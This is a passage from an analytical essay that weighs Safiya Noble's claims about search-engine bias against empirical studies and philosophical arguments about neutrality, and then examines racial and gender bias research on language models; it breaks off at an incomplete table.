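In November 2023, 459 Americans took part in an experiment much like the one on images and text. Some searched Google Images for pictures of occupations, uploaded one for each and estimated the average age of people in that job. Those who uploaded a woman's picture gave estimates 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded a man's.

Because participants chose their own pictures, the five-year difference in their age estimates can't be attributed to the pictures alone. Someone who already thought of an occupation as young and female may have picked a young woman for that reason. The differences are smaller when compared with a control group, who had searched for things like guitars. People who uploaded a woman guessed 1.75 years lower than the control group, and people who uploaded a man guessed 0.64 years higher. The gap between them is 2.39 years, less than half of the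 headline figure.

Even the control group thought that workers were 2.15 years younger in jobs they associated with women. Searching for pictures widened that difference by 0.84 years. This increase is probably the fairest estimate of what the images added, and it was measurable after only a few minutes of searching.

#### The ChatGPT résumés

The researchers then tested OpenAI's ChatGPT. In June 2024 they had its GPT-4o mini model write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The women in these résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less experience.

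They also asked the model to score the résumés from 1 to 100, including several thousand that it had written without names. Scores rose with age, and men's rose faster than women's by 0.04 points per year, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men scored highest, but young women scored higher than young men, so the model did not simply mark women down.

A gap of about a point could matter when an employer interviews only the top few of several hundred applicants. But the model was scoring résumés it had written itself, and it had given older applicants more experience, which is a legitimate reason for a higher score. A cleaner test would put different names on identical résumés. GPT-4o mini was also a small model and has long been superseded, so these scores are not a guide to how chatbots behave in 2026.

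### Race and sexualised results

Race has had much less attention than sex. Metaxa and colleagues found that in an occupation where 22% of workers were people of colour, only 16% of the people in the images were. The images therefore showed 73% as many people of colour as they would have if they had matched the workforce, compared with 84% for women. *Perceptions in Pixels* (Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reports that Metaxa's team also changed the mix of people in the results and found that this affected how interested viewers were in a job and whether they expected to feel valued in it. A search page could therefore put someone off a career without changing their estimate of who works in it.

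Search results can also overrepresent people who are not white. Gleason and colleagues cite an audit of six search engines that found this in images of migrants. If results followed stereotypes, one would expect white faces for jobs and other faces for migration. This pattern is closer to Noble's argument than a simple shortage of non-white faces would be.

Most of these studies used queries that researchers made up. Gleason and colleagues instead collected 54,070 different image searches from 643 Americans and ran them on Google and Bing. About 3% (1,481) were open-ended searches for people, and fashion was by far the most common subject. In a sample of 220 of these, both engines showed similar numbers of women and men. This is evidence against assuming that the shortage of women in job searches extends to everything, although the estimates for single subjects were very imprecise (between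 46% and 83% women for fashion).

About two-thirds of the faces had one of the three lightest skin tones on a ten-point scale. The researchers compared this with the middle of the scale because they had no figures for the skin tones of Americans. But the middle of the scale need not match the typical skin tone of Americans, most of whom are white, so the study cannot show whether the engines overrepresented light-skinned people. Its finding on age is firmer, since more than 80% of the faces looked 40 or younger, while the median age of Americans is about 39.

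In a systematic study of autocomplete cited by Kay and colleagues, Paul Baker and Amanda Potts found that Google suggested more negative questions about racial and sexual minorities than about other groups. This supports Noble's reading of "why are black women so" as part of a wider pattern, but it does not show how common the views behind those questions are.

Sexualised results are the closest match to Noble's first search. Kay and colleagues noticed that the women in their image results for "construction worker" tended to be sexualised caricatures of construction workers. In a separate test, people rated images that went against a job's stereotype as less professional and less appropriate. The researchers acknowledged that the raters' own prejudices may explain part of this. Still, search results can include a reasonable number of women and portray them in a demeaning way.

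*"Foreign beauties want to meet you"* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2022) audited Google's text results about men and women of different nationalities. It found sexualised results about women, particularly those from the global South and East, among both organic results and advertisements. This is good support for Noble's claim that the problem went beyond one phrase, and it dates from a decade after pornography lost its place at the top of the results for "black girls". But nationality is not the same as race, and the audit cannot show what Google returned for searches about Black American girls in 2011.

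The measurements support Noble's view that results can misrepresent a group while looking like plain information, and that people absorb some of what they see. There is less support for her claim that such harm is fundamental to the web, because the average gaps are modest and open-ended searches for people are uncommon. Her argument about profit remains untested because none of these researchers compared results that earn Google money with results that do not.

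The same is true of her central example, partly because of how researchers choose their queries. Gleason and colleagues left out every search that named a race or sex, since the searcher had already specified who should appear. They also removed 659 searches that returned too many sexual images, to protect the people they had hired to label faces. Both decisions were sensible, but either one would have excluded the search for "black girls" that Noble made in 2011. The researchers found that Black participants were more likely than others to add the word "Black" to their searches, so the study excluded queries that Black users especially rely on.

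## Can a search engine be neutral, and what does belief in its neutrality hide?

A search engine can be neutral in some senses but not in all. Google's engineers can apply one rule to every page, leave race and sex out of the code and intend no harm, and the results can still disadvantage one group. They cannot rank pages without deciding which qualities count, so Noble is right that search is not a value-free technology. She also holds that belief in its neutrality hides the bias. Whether it does depends partly on how many people believe search is neutral, and the evidence on this is mixed.

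### Five meanings of "neutral"

People who call a search engine neutral may mean any of these things:

1. It is a tool with no values of its own.
2. It applies one rule to every page.
3. Nobody who built it intended to discriminate.
4. It does not use race or sex as an input.
5. It gives different groups equal outcomes.

Suppose a search engine lists six hair salons in a mostly white town. White women own A, B and C, and Black women own D, E and F. Most customers choose a salon whose owner shares their race, so the white-owned salons have more customers and more reviews. A phone screen has room for four salons.

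| Salon | Owner | Reviews | Average rating | Place by reviews | Place by rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White | 120 | 4.2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | White | 90 | 4.5 | 2 | 3 |
| C | White | 60 | 4.0 | 3 | 6 |
| D | Black | 40 | 4.8 | 4 | 1 |
| E | Black | 30 | 4.6 | 5 | 2 |
| F | Black | 20 | 4.1 | 6 | 5 |

Black owners get one of the four places if the engine ranks salons by number of reviews, and two if it ranks them by average rating. Either way, it applies the same rule to every salon and has no record of the owners' race, and its engineers may have had no wish to discriminate. Only ranking by rating gives equal outcomes, and that depends on the screen having four places, since a screen with two would show D and E. Neither rule is obviously better. The number of reviews partly measures the size of a salon's clientele, but an average of 20 ratings is less reliable than an average of 120.

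An engineer who wanted to keep Black-owned salons off the screen could choose to rank salons by review count for that reason. The rule and the results would be the same as before, and only the intent would differ. An engine that reserved two places for each group would guarantee equal outcomes, but it would have to use race.

Even "equal outcomes" is ambiguous. Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, imagines a newspaper that cannot treat both candidates and parties equally. It can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans, and chooses at random. If it draws from all six names, every candidate has the same chance, but a Republican is twice as likely as a Democrat to get the interview. If it first tosses a coin to pick the party and then draws a name, the parties have equal chances, but each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each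 Republican only one in eight.

Google mostly claims to apply one rule. In *How we keep Search relevant and useful*, it says it does not use "human curation" to collect or arrange web results. The rule is less uniform than this suggests, because the weight of each ranking factor varies with the query, as Google explains in *How results are automatically generated*. Freshness, for example, counts for more in a search about the news than in one for a dictionary definition. Somebody has to decide which queries get which treatment. Google plainly failed to apply one rule in the shopping case, where it exempted its own service from rules that pushed similar sites down.

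### Do tools have values?

The claim that a tool has no values of its own is older than search engines. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, illustrates it with a knife, which one person may use to murder somebody and another to peel an apple for someone who is starving. On this view, any praise or blame belongs to the user, not the knife. A defender of Google could similarly argue that a ranking formula is only arithmetic, and that the fault lies with the people who publish pornography or search for it.

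Winner (1980), a political theorist, gave the classic statement of the opposite view in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*. He held that machines can "embody specific forms of power and authority" and that people can fairly judge them for it. His best-known example was the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. According to Winner, the planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who often had no car, away from his beaches. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later disputed the story, partly because the parkways were closed to buses anyway.

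Winner's discussion of a tomato-harvesting machine is closer to Noble's subject, because he did not accuse anyone of plotting harm. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine to make harvesting cheaper. Only large growers could use it profitably, so many small growers gave up and thousands of farm workers lost their jobs. Winner thought the research had long favoured big farming interests and that the machine strengthened them further. A search ranking can likewise favour pornographers without anyone planning it.

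The philosopher Joseph Pitt has given the fullest defence of the view that tools are neutral, in an essay whose title begins "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". He argues that values belong to people, because only people make choices. If Moses's bridges contained racism, he says, we should be able to point to it, but we would find only building materials. He adds that many people with different aims help design anything large, so it is unclear whose values the finished object would contain.

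Noble writes that search results reflect the values of Google's "commercial partners and advertisers". Pitt would ask, fairly, which partner's values they reflect and what decision led to that. Nobody outside Google can answer those questions about the results for "black girls".

Miller replies that claims about values in technology can be literally true and can be tested. An object's material properties affect what people can do with it long after its designers have left. An essay published by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, discusses a related argument by the philosopher David Morrow, who holds that technologies are not always neutral because they make some options easier or harder to choose. A search engine does this with every ranking, because lower results take more effort to reach.

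The salon rankings suggest a test for this sort of value. If the salons and reviews stay the same and only the rule changes, C falls from third place to last and E rises from fifth to second. Whoever chose the rule caused that difference and owes C's owner a reason for it. Pitt could accept this, because he never denied that designers make choices. His disagreement with Miller therefore matters less to Noble's argument than it seems to. She needs to claim only that people's choices affect the ranking and continue to affect it when nobody is paying attention to them.

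### Could an ideal engineer leave values out?

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson considers whether Google's engineers only fall short of a standard that better ones could meet. She concludes that even a superhuman engineer with no self-interest could not build a value-free program for making decisions about real people. She sets aside the pressure on real engineers to make money, and quickly dismisses the crude belief that algorithms are just mathematics and data just facts, because data carry the patterns of the society they come from.

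Part of her reason is that data never settle a conclusion by themselves, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Suppose pornographic sites receive 700 of every 1,000 clicks for "black girls". Most searchers may want pornography, or they may click on whatever comes first. The count fits both explanations, so an engineer has to add an assumption before the program can learn anything from it. The most basic assumption is that the future will resemble the past. Programs that rely on it tend to repeat past injustices in their predictions. Johnson says that, on a very blunt analysis, this accounts for all algorithmic bias.

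However, an assumption need not be a moral one. Defenders of value-free science accept that researchers prefer theories that are accurate, consistent and simple. They ask only that social and political values stay out of the inference. Johnson answers with arguments from feminist philosophers of science, including one known as inductive risk. A decision based on incomplete evidence may be wrong, and how much evidence is enough depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

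The same reasoning applies to search. Suppose, as in the earlier example of learning from clicks, that 700 of every 1,000 people who type "black girls" want pornography and 300 do not, and that an engineer somehow knows this. Putting pornography first gives 300 people the wrong page, and putting something else first gives 700 people the wrong page. An engine that counts every disappointed searcher equally will put pornography first. But the 700 can easily add a word to the query, whereas the 300 may include children. If a mistake does *h* times as much harm to one of the 300 as to one of the 700, then putting pornography first does less harm overall only when

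300*h* < 700

which means that *h* must be below about 2.3. No amount of click data can supply *h*. Setting it at 1 may look like leaving values out, but it amounts to judging that a girl's encounter with pornography matters no more than a man's having to type another word.

Johnson considers a fallback position, in which the value-free ideal applies only when a program updates its probabilities from fixed evidence. She grants that this might be defensible, but thinks it would implausibly limit the use of machine learning. A search engine limited to that step could estimate what people want but couldn't produce a results page.

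Johnson's argument gives Noble good reason to reject the claim that a ranking is pure calculation. It doesn't show that the values in Google's ranking were racist, sexist or commercial, because an engineer who set *h* at 10 to protect children would also be making a value judgment.

### Every ranking prefers some pages

The law professor James Grimmelmann points out that only a few sites fit on the first page of results, so any order, whether alphabetical, by links or by politics, leaves others out. In a 2009 essay, he calls the choice of which sites to include "The Google Dilemma". In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2011), he examined proposals to require neutrality by law. He found eight meanings of the term and thought that none of them worked. Treating all websites equally makes no sense, because people use a search engine to tell websites apart. A duty to return the most relevant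 results would be too vague to enforce, because he thinks search always involves guessing what many different users intend. A duty to return only "good" results would let regulators decide what people may see.

If every ranking prefers some pages, Google cannot answer Noble by saying its ranking has no preferences. But "biased" is then a weak accusation, because it applies to every ranking, and a critic has to show that a better preference was available. Grimmelmann similarly argues that a court cannot call a search engine irresponsible without some idea of what responsible conduct would have been.

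Phillips-Brown tries to defend the charge of bias. On this account, a search engine that aims at relevance is neutral only if relevance alone affects its ranking, which is impossible because relevance has several dimensions. For example, a child might type "hurricanes" out of curiosity. One page explains in detail how hurricanes form and then describes an obscure storm called Hortense. Another explains very little but covers Hurricane Katrina, which people discuss far more. Neither the idea of relevance nor the child's purpose determines how to weigh detail against popularity, so the ranking has to draw on some other value.

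Phillips-Brown says such a value *complements* relevance when it fills a gap of this kind, and *overrides* relevance when it puts a less relevant page above a more relevant one. Google could have avoided overriding relevance in the shopping case, so its rivals had a fair complaint. Complementing relevance is unavoidable, so critics can sensibly object only to which value fills the gap. For example, a heavy weight on popularity would push Black-run businesses down the page wherever they had fewer customers, as happened to salons D, E and F.

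Sexualised results for "black girls" were avoidable too, since the major search engines no longer return them. Phillips-Brown notes that in mid-2024 these engines still returned such results for "Argentinian girls" and "Thai girls".

Grimmelmann's argument rebuts the complaint that Google prefers some pages over others, but not the complaint that it prefers the wrong ones. For the query "black girls", Noble can point to an obvious alternative, a page about girls. For other queries, such as an image search for "CEO", there is no agreed standard for which results are right.

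Grimmelmann later argued in *Speech Engines* that a search engine is best understood as an adviser that helps people find what they want, rather than as a passive conduit or an opinionated editor. By that standard, Google failed Noble when she was looking for something her stepdaughter would enjoy, but it may have given many other searchers what they wanted. An adviser's duty is to the client, so this standard leaves out the girls the page described.

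### Do people think search is neutral?

Noble's claim that belief in neutrality hides bias assumes that the belief is common. The 2012 Pew survey she cites gives this assumption some support. It found that most users trusted the information and that 66% called search engines a fair and unbiased source. Noble compares the 66% with 64% in 2005, but the earlier figure covers only people who searched at least daily.

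Pew's question does not separate the meanings of "neutral". Someone might call search unbiased because it doesn't favour a political party, without having thought about race. The belief was also not universal, since only two-thirds of users agreed that search is unbiased.

A later Pew survey counts against the assumption that the public as a whole regards technology as neutral. Johnson reports that in 2018, the year *Algorithms of Oppression* came out, 58% of people thought computer programs would always reflect human biases, while 40% thought programs could make decisions free from them. The questions were about programs in general, so the answers don't show that trust in search had fallen. A person can distrust algorithms and still believe what Google shows about a film star's age.

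Both surveys are now old. A claim about what people believe in 2026 would need a recent survey about search engines in particular, preferably one that asked separately whether they have a political slant and whether they treat racial groups alike.

People can also rely on a ranking without having any opinion about it. In Joachims's click study, a result drew far more clicks after it moved to the top. People may have clicked it because they trusted the ranking, or just as easily because they were in a hurry. Noble's argument would still hold if they were in a hurry, because a hurried reader also fails to ask why one page outranks another. But the remedy would be different, because teaching people that algorithms are biased won't give them more time.

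### High rank as a sign of truth

Noble thinks people treat the top search result as the most popular page, the most credible, or both. She quotes Alexander Halavais, a scholar of search engines, who wrote that they have become "an object of faith". If he is right, a demeaning result does more damage near the top of Google than on an obscure website, because readers believe an impartial process ranked it highly.

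Noble's main experimental evidence comes from a 2013 study by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson. They found that putting stories favourable to one political candidate first in search results shifted participants' preferences. Three-quarters of the participants did not notice the manipulation. Noble describes the effect on voting as dramatic, but voters in a real campaign, unlike participants in an experiment, also hear about the candidates from many other places. Her argument also depends on whether people who think search is neutral are easier to influence than people who don't, which the study didn't test.

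Pranksters and activists acted as though a high search ranking carried authority. Grimmelmann observes that the Democrats who linked the phrase "miserable failure" to George W. Bush could make it look as if Google agreed with them. The trick was worth the effort only because readers saw the ranking as more than the result of people making links.

### "The computers did it"

Belief in neutrality also affects whom people blame. In 2004 the top Google result for "Jew" was Jew Watch, an antisemitic website. Krane, a Google spokesman, told the Jewish Journal that links from other sites had put it there. Google would not alter the results, but Krane promised to tell its engineers, who might change them by refining the algorithm. The distinction between altering results and refining the algorithm is thin, because a company that adjusts its formula in response to a bad result is altering that result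 on purpose.

The following month a Google representative went further. *Google Can't Control its Own Engine* (2004), published by Search Engine Roundtable, quotes him as saying that algorithms alone determined the results, which "essentially reflect the popular opinion of the Web", and that Google was "not able to make any manual changes". According to H2O, an online casebook for law students, the company also said that "the objectivity of our ranking function" prevented it from acting.

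In a notice posted with the results, Google explained that Jewish organisations usually write "Jewish", while "Jew" often appears in antisemitic writing. The linguist Geoffrey Nunberg gave a similar account in a 2012 message headed *"Jew" in Wikipedia*, adding that Google's policy was to remove only sites illegal in the country concerned. This was a reasonable explanation of how Jew Watch had come first. But Google also declared in the notice that neither its staff's beliefs nor "the opinions of the general public" affected the results. That contradicted the mirror defence its representative had just offered, which attributed the results entirely to public opinion.

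Grimmelmann paraphrases the notice as "don't blame us, the computers did it" and replies that the programmers told the computers what to do. Different instructions could have put a different site first.

Google could also intervene in its results. Noble cites a 2002 study by Benjamin Edelman and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard, which concluded that Google was already filtering out neo-Nazi material where local law required it. Grimmelmann found that Jew Watch did not appear on Google's German site, where Google posted a notice that it had removed three results for legal reasons. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that an older Google system for categorizing pages had tagged Jew Watch as a hate site.

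Google also argued differently in court. In 2002 an Oklahoma company called Search King dropped overnight from 8 to 4 on Google's ten-point PageRank scale. Some observers accused the company of running a link farm, in which sites link to one another only to raise their rank. When Search King sued, Google admitted nothing, in Grimmelmann's summary, but argued that if it had demoted the company by hand, it would have had good reason. It did not attribute the drop to its computers. The court ruled for Google, holding that the First Amendment protects its rankings as speech. Google could therefore present a ranking to the public as the output of a machine, while the law protected it as the company's own expression.

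Google had a respectable reason to leave Jew Watch alone. A company that removed whatever people complained about would soon be judging disputes across the web. The Independent quoted Google as saying it would not remove a page "simply because its content is unpopular". Google was defending a decision not to act, and it would have been more candid to say so.

Google's explanation satisfied some of the people the company had offended. The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that fights antisemitism, said it was "extremely pleased" that Google had listened. One of its regional directors, Jonathan Bernstein, told the Jewish Journal that Jewish people shared some of the responsibility with Google. But Noble found that in 2012, eight years later, a search for "Jew" still returned a mix of antisemitic and informative sites, with a link to Google's disclaimer at the bottom of the page.

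A Jewish activist got a faster result by asking people to link the word "Jew" to its Wikipedia article. Neo-Nazi sites organised links of their own in reply, but the activist's campaign eventually pushed the Wikipedia page above Jew Watch in the search results.

In December 2016, a page by the neo-Nazi group Stormfront came first in Google's results for "did the Holocaust happen?" Google's spokesperson said its algorithms used hundreds of factors to calculate relevance. By 20 December the company had changed the algorithm to demote such sites, as Roberts (2016) reported in *Google Demotes Holocaust Denial and Hate Sites in Update to Algorithm*. Phillips-Brown partly accepts the spokesperson's excuse, because Holocaust denial is relevant to whether the Holocaust happened. An engine designed only for relevance would therefore rank the page highly, and Google had to add truth as a further aim.

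This concedes too much to Google. Phillips-Brown also holds that relevance depends on the searcher's purpose, and most people who ask whether an event happened want to find out. Even if pages denying the event were as relevant as pages documenting it, relevance would not justify ranking the denial first.

### One page at a time

A searcher normally sees one page of results, and nothing on it shows what another query, country or formula would have produced. Grimmelmann compared image results for "tiananmen" on Google's American and Chinese sites. The American page featured the 1989 photograph of a man facing a line of tanks. The Chinese page mostly showed the gate the square is named after, with a notice that local rules had kept some results out. Either page could look like a fair selection to someone who never saw the other. Grimmelmann adds that many Chinese people associate the square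 with Mao Zedong's proclamation of the People's Republic there in 1949, and might think the American page is the slanted one.

Kabir Ali's video about "three black teenagers" was effective because it put two pages of search results side by side. People rarely make such comparisons themselves, and they have even less reason to if they trust the ranking. Even a sceptic sees only one page at a time and may not guess which comparison would be revealing.

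### Leaving race out of the code

A program can discriminate by race even if it never receives a person's race. Latanya Sweeney tested one such case in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013). Companies that sell public records run advertisements that appear when someone searches for a person's name. Some of these advertisements have neutral wording, while others suggest an arrest, such as "Trevon Jones, Arrested?" Sweeney searched for 2,184 personal names on two websites that carried advertisements from Google AdSense, Google's service for placing them on web pages. She used first names that American parents give mostly to Black babies or mostly to white ones.

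On the website with more of these advertisements, a Black-identifying name was 25% more likely to bring up one that suggested an arrest. This is a relative difference, so if the arrest wording appeared for 40 of every 100 white-identifying names, it would appear for 50 of every 100 Black-identifying ones. The Markup later described the advertisements as "far more likely" for Black names, which makes the gap sound larger than it was. The most striking exception was Dustin, a name given mainly to white babies, which brought up the arrest wording 81% of the time on one site and every time on the other.

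The wording appeared whether or not the advertiser's database held an arrest record for anyone with that name. An employer who looked up an applicant could therefore see an ad suggesting an arrest beside the name of someone who had never been arrested. Sweeney did not measure whether anyone lost a job because of the ads, so her study shows a representational harm but only the possibility of an allocative one.

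Both companies denied using race. Google said its advertising system "does not conduct any racial profiling" and that advertisers choose their own keywords. One of the record companies said it had no technology that could connect a name with a race. According to Sweeney, the advertiser also said it had given Google the same wording for groups of last names, regardless of first names. All these statements could be true and the disparity could still arise, because a first name can act as a proxy for race.

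A proxy variable is information that stands in for other information because the two tend to go together. Suppose 100 people have the first name X, 90 of them Black and 10 white. Another 100 have the name Y, 10 of them Black and 90 white. An advertiser supplies two ad texts for all 200 people, one neutral and one that mentions arrest, and the software learns to show whichever gets more clicks.

| First name | Clicks per 100 views, neutral text | Clicks per 100 views, arrest text | Text the software chooses |
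|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 6 | Arrest |
| Y | 4 | 3 | Neutral |

The software now shows the arrest text for everyone called X and nobody called Y, so the text appears for 90 of the 100 Black people and only 10 of the 100 white people. The data don't include race, and the software treats everyone with the same first name alike. In this example the difference comes from the people who click, who may be quicker to suspect a crime when a name sounds Black to them. Their clicks lead the software to show the arrest text for everyone with that name.

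Sweeney could not see the click data, so she could not tell whether this had happened. Her abstract leaves open whether Google's technology was exposing a racial bias in society. Alternatively, the record company may have chosen its wording by first name after all. Sweeney studied advertisements, and the organic ranking may work differently.

Sweeney's study is enough to refute the idea that leaving race out of a program makes its results fair. Deleting first names would not guarantee fairness either, because a surname or neighbourhood can also hint at race. To find out whether such proxies affect the results, someone has to compare the results by race, which requires the information the program leaves out. Sweeney could do this because she started with names whose racial associations she already knew.

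## Does the argument carry over to language models?

Only part of Noble's argument carries over to language models. Models produce stereotypes that nobody asked for, including some much older than the web, and users can't see where they came from. But the bias no longer always favours the same groups. In recent hiring tests, most models favoured women and Black applicants or treated the groups alike, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that automated systems harm Black women as part of their normal operation.

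Her first premise needs rewording because a chatbot has no results page. For a language model, the premise is that the model stereotypes people even when the user doesn't mention race or sex.

### Where bias can enter

Developers first collect text, much of it from the web, and filter out what they don't want. A filter that dropped every page with explicit sexual words would have removed the pornography Noble found in 2011. It might also remove sex education and a lot of writing by gay people, so someone has to decide which losses to accept.

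The model then learns to predict the next word. Suppose that in the training text "the nurse said that" comes before "she" 90 times and before "he" 10 times. A model that had learned only from these counts would give "she" a probability of 90%. (Real models learn from many similar phrases at once, but the aim is the same.) The model can learn that nurses are usually women even if none of those 100 sentences is prejudiced.

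The output also depends on how the software chooses between the words. Many developers use a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. If p is the original probability of "she" and "he" is the only alternative, then

new probability of "she" = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

| "She" in the training text | Output at T = 1 | Output at T = 0.5 | Output as T approaches 0 |
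|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 100% |

At the lowest temperatures, the software always picks the most likely word, so if 60% of the people in a job are women in the training text, all of them are women in the output. This amplifies the imbalance even if nobody intends it.

A developer can't remove every imbalance, because language models work by learning which words go together more often than others, as *AI biases as asymmetries* explains. Someone has to choose which imbalances to keep, much as a search engine has to rank some pages above others.

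Developers then tune the model, often by having people compare or score its answers and adjusting it towards the ones those people prefer. This can make a large difference to the model's biases. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the untuned models favoured the "we" group and disparaged outsiders, but only some of the tuned ones did. But raters can correct only what they see. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) note that common collections of ratings have no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of different dialects equally.

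Developers also write rules. They use some to guide the raters, some directly in training, and others as instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A rule such as "treat all applicants fairly" does not specify what fairness requires.

The last influence is the user's prompt. "Describe an engineer" and "describe a team of ten engineers" may produce quite different people, because only the second gives the model several people to vary.

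### Bender, Gebru and Noble on AI

The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their colleagues made the best-known case that language models inherit the web's imbalances, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) cites it for the claim that web text over-represents dominant viewpoints. Collecting more text doesn't fix this if the same kinds of people write most of it.

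Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) reports that Google fired Gebru in 2020 for writing a paper that warned about the costs of large language models and their tendency to promote racism. Google said at the time that she had resigned. Gebru repeated the central point in an August 2026 interview, saying that the internet "represents hegemonic views" and that Wikipedia is "overwhelmingly Western and male".

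This argument is close to Noble's but doesn't need her premise about advertising, since a charity that trained a model on the same text would face the same problem. It works best for untuned models, because tuning can make a model write differently from the text it learned from. Knowing who wrote the web therefore isn't enough to predict what a finished chatbot will write.

Noble has also discussed AI. In *Is A.I. Going to Murder Us?*, Harriot (2026) interviewed her in September and asked whether AI is a bigger threat than capitalism, white supremacy or authoritarianism. He summarized her view in his introduction as "we might not have to choose". The wording is Harriot's, but it fits her book, in which racism and the pursuit of profit work through technology rather than compete with it.

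### Prejudice against a dialect

The closest parallel to Noble's historical argument comes from research on African American English, a dialect with its own grammar. Hofmann and colleagues took 2,019 tweets in the dialect, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and paired them with translations into standard American English. Using prompts that never mentioned race, they measured how likely a model was to describe the writer with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent". If "lazy" had a probability of 0.3% after the original tweet and 0.2% after the translation, the model would associate the word 1.5 times as strongly with the dialect as with standard American English.

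The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4. In three older models, the five words most strongly associated with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Those three words were also among the five that Americans chose to describe Black people in surveys from 1933 and 1951. When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive words, such as "brilliant".

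Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had been tuned with human ratings. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the words that the models openly applied to African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The favourability of the words they associated with African American English barely moved, from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be chance. These results strongly support Noble's claim that new systems renew old stereotypes. They also resemble the pattern she complains about, in which companies remove embarrassing results and leave the cause alone. But the comparison covers only two models, and later developers may have tuned theirs differently.

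When the researchers asked models to make decisions, the models matched African American English with jobs such as cook and guard, and standard English with jobs such as professor and economist. In imaginary trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard English. These figures show a prejudice in the models, but they can't be used to predict how many people it would harm, because no court decides a case on one tweet.

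Hofmann and colleagues used Appalachian English and text containing errors to test whether the models mark down any informal writing. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against non-standard text fully explained the results.

#### Later replications

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, gave the same pairs of tweets to Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 and asked for scores from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. All three models gave the standard English versions better scores, and the gap generally grew when a prompt included both versions. For DeepSeek-V3, it grew by about half. This matters for hiring because employers usually compare applicants.

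Some of that gap may reflect a preference for formal prose, because the models were rating the tweets themselves and the largest differences in separate ratings were for traits such as "articulation" and "unsophistication". Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, which they present as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. But Hofmann's team named a group of people rather than a way of writing, and a model could easily have learned to be polite about the group but not about the writing.

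Abdullah and Orji extended the test to ten models that anyone can download. They measured which words the models associated with a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, depending on how the person wrote. Negative words were on average about 17% more likely after African American English than after standard American English. The models also associated Nigerian Pidgin with negative words, especially "foreign" for a neighbour and "corrupt" for a tenant.

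These effects are small. When the researchers replaced the dialects with trivial differences, such as liking red or liking blue, the gaps were only modestly smaller. Some opposites also rose together, with both "loud" and "quiet" becoming more likely after Nigerian Pidgin, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. And negative words were less likely after Nigerian Standard English than after the American standard, so the models did not penalise every variety of English that Black people speak. (A language model had written the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them.)

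Abdullah and Orji suggest that models judge people more harshly whose language is hard for the models to predict. They report a correlation of 0.92 between the two, but it comes from just four data points, one for each variety of English, which is too few to rely on.

Models can also disadvantage a dialect without insulting anyone, which a test that looked only for hostile words would miss. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models and found that they were more likely to continue in standard English, even after text in African American English. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models writing in the dialect underused its grammar and gave stereotyped accounts of Black people's lives in a very positive tone.

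### Models that pass the obvious tests

A model can avoid open prejudice and still sort people by stereotype. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) first gave GPT-4 a standard test with questions designed to elicit guesses based on a person's social group. 98% of the time, GPT-4 correctly answered that it didn't have enough information.

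They then adapted a psychological test of hidden associations. The model received a list of words and had to write one of two labels after each, such as "girl" or "boy". In one response, GPT-4 gave "girl" five of the seven humanities subjects and two of the seven sciences, and "boy" the rest. The score adds up how often each label received its stereotypical words and subtracts 1:

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

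A score of 0 means no stereotype and 1 means a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 1 in another example, where it gave all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black".

Across eight models and 21 stereotypes, Bai and colleagues found significant bias for 19. Some of this bias ran against the usual prejudice, since the models associated gay people with positive words. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, count 15 biases in the expected direction. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found the same split between open and hidden stereotypes in other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

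The black-and-white result is weaker evidence of racial bias than it seems, because English uses both words for many things besides people, as in "a black mood". Bias was weaker, though still present, when the test used African names. The prompt also forces a choice, and someone asked to sort "wedding" and "office" between Julia and Ben may assume that the puzzle has a stereotypical answer.

Bai and colleagues tested whether the associations affect decisions by having GPT-4 write short profiles of a Black and a white candidate and recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretary job. It recommended the Black candidate for the secretary job more often than the white candidate. Overall, decisions were less biased than word associations, and the models refused about a fifth of the requests.

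Apsel and Jones repeated the word test on newer models, with and without written reasoning before the answer. They used 15 stereotypes and ran each test 50 times.

| Models | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
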